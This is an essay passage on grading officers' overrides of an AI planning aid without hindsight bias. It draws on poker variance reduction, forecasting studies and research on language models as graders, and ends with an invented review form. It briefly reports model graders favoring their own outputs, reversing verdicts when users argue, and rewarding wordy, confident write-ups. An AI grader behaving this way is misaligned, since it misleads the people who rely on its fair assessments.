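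In no-limit poker, AIVAT cut the number of hands needed for a statistical conclusion more than tenfold. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that it reduced the standard deviation by 68% when a small program played against itself, so it also needed about a tenth as many hands. According to *PokerSkill* (2026), a version used to test language models reduced the variance about thirtyfold, so 5,000 hands were as informative as 150,000 without it. The method can also reverse a verdict, as when the poker program Pluribus finished one experiment against professionals with a loss but the corrected scores showed that it had played better than they did.

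If officers' records could be improved as much, a commander might need about 7 contested choices instead of 67 to tell a good decision-maker from someone tossing a coin. But the proof requires the true probabilities of the chance events, which are known for a deck of cards but not for an enemy commander. In an exercise, the staff could come close to meeting this requirement by rolling dice to choose the opposing force's plan, at odds fixed in advance, and by deciding what reports each plan would generate.

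The estimates must also be fixed before anyone sees the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, deliberately broke this rule with the Pluribus data. By adjusting the estimates afterwards, they could "prove" that any given player had won or lost. In another test, the adjusted scores showed every player winning more than two big blinds (poker's standard forced bet) per hand. Players cannot all win at once, and that margin is 20 times what poker players consider immense. An investigator who adjusts a battle simulation after seeing the outcome could distort the results in the same way without intending to.

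### Language models as graders

A language model could read every file on an override, including the hundreds no human reviewer would have time for. Unlike a human reviewer, it can grade the same decision many times without remembering its earlier attempts. Whether it would grade fairly depends on the model and how people use it.

Toubia and colleagues' simulated participants showed no outcome bias about surgery, but mainly because they approved of the doctor in every case. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 replication of research on legal responsibility in which language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people.

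Newer models did better in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026). The models read short everyday situations and estimated how likely a given consequence was. In separate sessions, they were told that the consequence had happened and instructed to set this aside. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash then gave it a slightly lower probability, on average, than when they hadn't been told, which is the opposite of hindsight bias. Without the instruction, the estimates were 3.9 points higher for Sonnet and 0.9 points higher for one of the Gemini settings. Everyday situations differ greatly from a disputed military decision, and nobody in them is to blame.

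Instructions to ignore information have failed in other settings. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked two older models to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. When GPT-4.1 was told to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and gender, the average gap between its answers and those it gave without that information grew from 3.85 to 9.24 on a log-odds scale. Putting the question to a fresh copy of the model that had never received the information did work. A headquarters can easily withhold a result in the same way, by giving a fresh copy only the file from before the attack.

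Hiding the outcome from a model that grades decisions will not work for famous cases such as the Vincennes shootdown, because the model may have learned the outcome in training. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *ExAnte* that models told to reason as of a past date still often used knowledge of later events.

Models may also write the lessons from a review, and a chance result can distort what they write. Nakayashiki gave 11 models a log showing that one of two tools was more reliable, and an account of a run in which that tool had failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from the run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, the log and a note that the last run had failed, and chose a tool for the next run. It chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note in place of the lesson. Lessons from lucky successes had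 almost no such effect.

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched to the worse tool after a chance failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39% of the time. Some of the switching was defensible, because half of the logs did not rule out a continuing fault, and most of the effect came from those logs.

The instructions for writing lessons also mattered. After a failure, the standard instruction was to explain why the run had failed and how to prevent it, which implies that something was wrong. Nakayashiki added a note to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, and the rate fell to 7.5%. The rate was 3.1% when the same instruction was used for successes and failures and allowed the answer that nothing needed to change. Neither remedy worked for every model. Because none of the failures reflected a real fault, the experiment can't show whether the remedies would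 also stop a model from learning when it should. Still, a military review form that includes the question "What will we change?" after every failure also implies that something was wrong.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes "fallacy oversight", in which a model grader overlooks faulty reasoning because the final answer is correct. It also cites evidence that models favor their own outputs, which is a reason not to let the model behind a planning aid grade officers who override its advice. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), model graders gave consistent verdicts when asked again neutrally but often reversed them when challenged. An officer might therefore be able to change a grade by arguing with the model.

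There is no simple way to certify a grader. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that it is often impractical to produce a list of correct decisions, and that a list of outcomes measures the wrong thing. But a headquarters can at least test a model for outcome bias by submitting the same file many times with both endings. If the grades differ by more than the file justifies, the model should grade only files with the ending removed, or not be used for grading.

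### The case against grading the process

An officer graded on process can learn to produce good paperwork. Long logs, many cited sources and a record of every option considered may impress a reviewer whether or not they improved the decision. A language model can make this easier by writing a plausible justification for any choice in seconds. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) reports a test in which a model grader ranked the decision system with the worst results highest, and that system's write-ups were wordy and confident. The test covered one task and one type of grader, but human reviewers also like a well-written file.

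Process grading can encourage conformity too. The safest process is usually the one in the manual, and an officer who sees that the manual doesn't fit may follow it anyway.

Reviewers may also disagree about what a good process is. *The Reliability of Peer Assessments of Quality of Care* (Goldman, 1992) reviewed studies in which doctors judged the same cases and concluded that they agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Results are at least a standard that everyone can observe. If one reviewer of the reserve decision thinks the radio reports justified estimating a 40% chance of a northern attack and another thinks 55%, they will disagree about whether the override was sound, and no rule about process will settle it.

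Experiments on accountability give some support to both sides. *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) found that expecting to justify how they made their judgments improved some aspects of people's judgment, while having to answer for the judgments' accuracy brought no such benefit.

Over a longer period, however, accountability for accuracy produced better forecasts than accountability for process. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Those who were accountable forecast better than those who weren't, and the advantage of accuracy accountability over process accountability grew with time. But forecasters who were accountable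 for process shared their knowledge more effectively, which helped other people forecast better. Accountability for both produced more accurate forecasts than accountability for process alone, and better knowledge sharing than accountability for accuracy alone.

Forecasters in the tournament answered many questions and saw their results, so they could learn which habits worked. People in a laboratory session have little chance to do that. By analogy, accountability for results should suit an officer who checks hundreds of AI-drafted orders better than one who places a reserve once. The tournament also scored probabilities, so a forecaster who said 65% and was wrong scored far better than one who said 99% and was wrong, but an officer who loses a crossing gets no credit for having been unsure.

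Organizations often fail to settle on a balance between judging results and judging process. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe "accountability ping-pong", in which critics blame an agency for missing a threat, then for raising a false alarm, and each time push it toward the opposite mistake. Pressure can swing between results and process in the same way. Leaders add procedures after a disaster, then demand results again when the procedures become slow and empty.

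Reliance on AI could easily follow this pattern. As long as reviewers blame failed overrides more than failed acceptances, cautious officers will accept some advice that is probably wrong. After a scandal about rubber-stamping, reviewers might blame failed acceptances more, and the same officers would reject some advice that is probably right. Both shifts could happen without the quality of the advice changing. Tetlock and Mellers recommend measuring accuracy in a way that all sides accept, and keeping judgments of probability separate from judgments of value. An officer would therefore log the chance of a northern attack and the importance of each crossing as separate entries.

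### A review form for one override

The form below applies these methods to the reserve decision in an exercise. All the entries are invented. The officer fills in the first four rows before the attack, and the reviewers sign their grades before they learn where the attack came.

| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| First judgment, before seeing the advice | Reserve south. Chance of a northern attack: 30%. |
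| The aid's advice | Reserve north. Chance of a northern attack: 60%. Newest data: 12 hours old. |
| Final choice | Override. Chance of a northern attack: 35%. Losing either crossing would be equally harmful. |
| Reasons and checks | Two radio reports of bridging equipment moving south, which the aid lacks. Called the southern outpost, no answer. Could not wait longer. |
| Blind grades | Reviewer A: 30% chance of a northern attack, sound. Reviewer B: 42%, sound. |
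| Replay, using a model fixed before the exercise | Reserve south: 352 crossings lost in 1,000 runs. Reserve north: 641 lost. Difference: 28.9 points, standard error 2.1. |
| Result | Northern attack. The crossing fell. |
| New facts about what the officer could have known | The bridging equipment was a decoy. Nobody could have established this in time. |
| Final grade | Sound, unchanged. |
| Lessons | Send radio reports to the aid automatically. No change to the rules on overriding. |
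| Forecast record | Brier score for this forecast: officer 0.42, aid 0.16. |

The two blind reviewers gave different probabilities but reached the same verdict, because both probabilities were below 50%. If Reviewer B had written 55%, a third reviewer would have read the file, also without knowing the result. The disagreement should stay on the form even after the third reviewer settles it, since a decision that careful reviewers disagree about is a close call and a poor reason to punish anyone.

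The result can still change the grade if it leads reviewers to discover something relevant about the decision. Suppose the opposing force had used the same decoy in two earlier exercises, and the staff had a report about it that the officer never opened. The reviewers could then justifiably lower the grade, but they would also have to lower it for an officer who never opened the report and whose crossing held.

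Before signing the lessons, the reviewers ask whether they would have written them after a southern attack. Feeding radio reports to the aid passes this test, but requiring approval for every override probably doesn't. They also check the wording for phrases that signal hindsight bias. *BAIT* (2026), a set of tests for biased language in news, lists some, such as "anyone could have seen this coming" and "they should have known". To keep such a phrase, a reviewer must cite a supporting document from before the attack.

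In the last row, the result counts but does not determine this grade. The aid's forecast was better this time, but one forecast proves very little. If the aid keeps scoring better over several dozen disagreements, the commander will have good evidence that officers should override it less often, even if every recorded override was sound when the officer made it.
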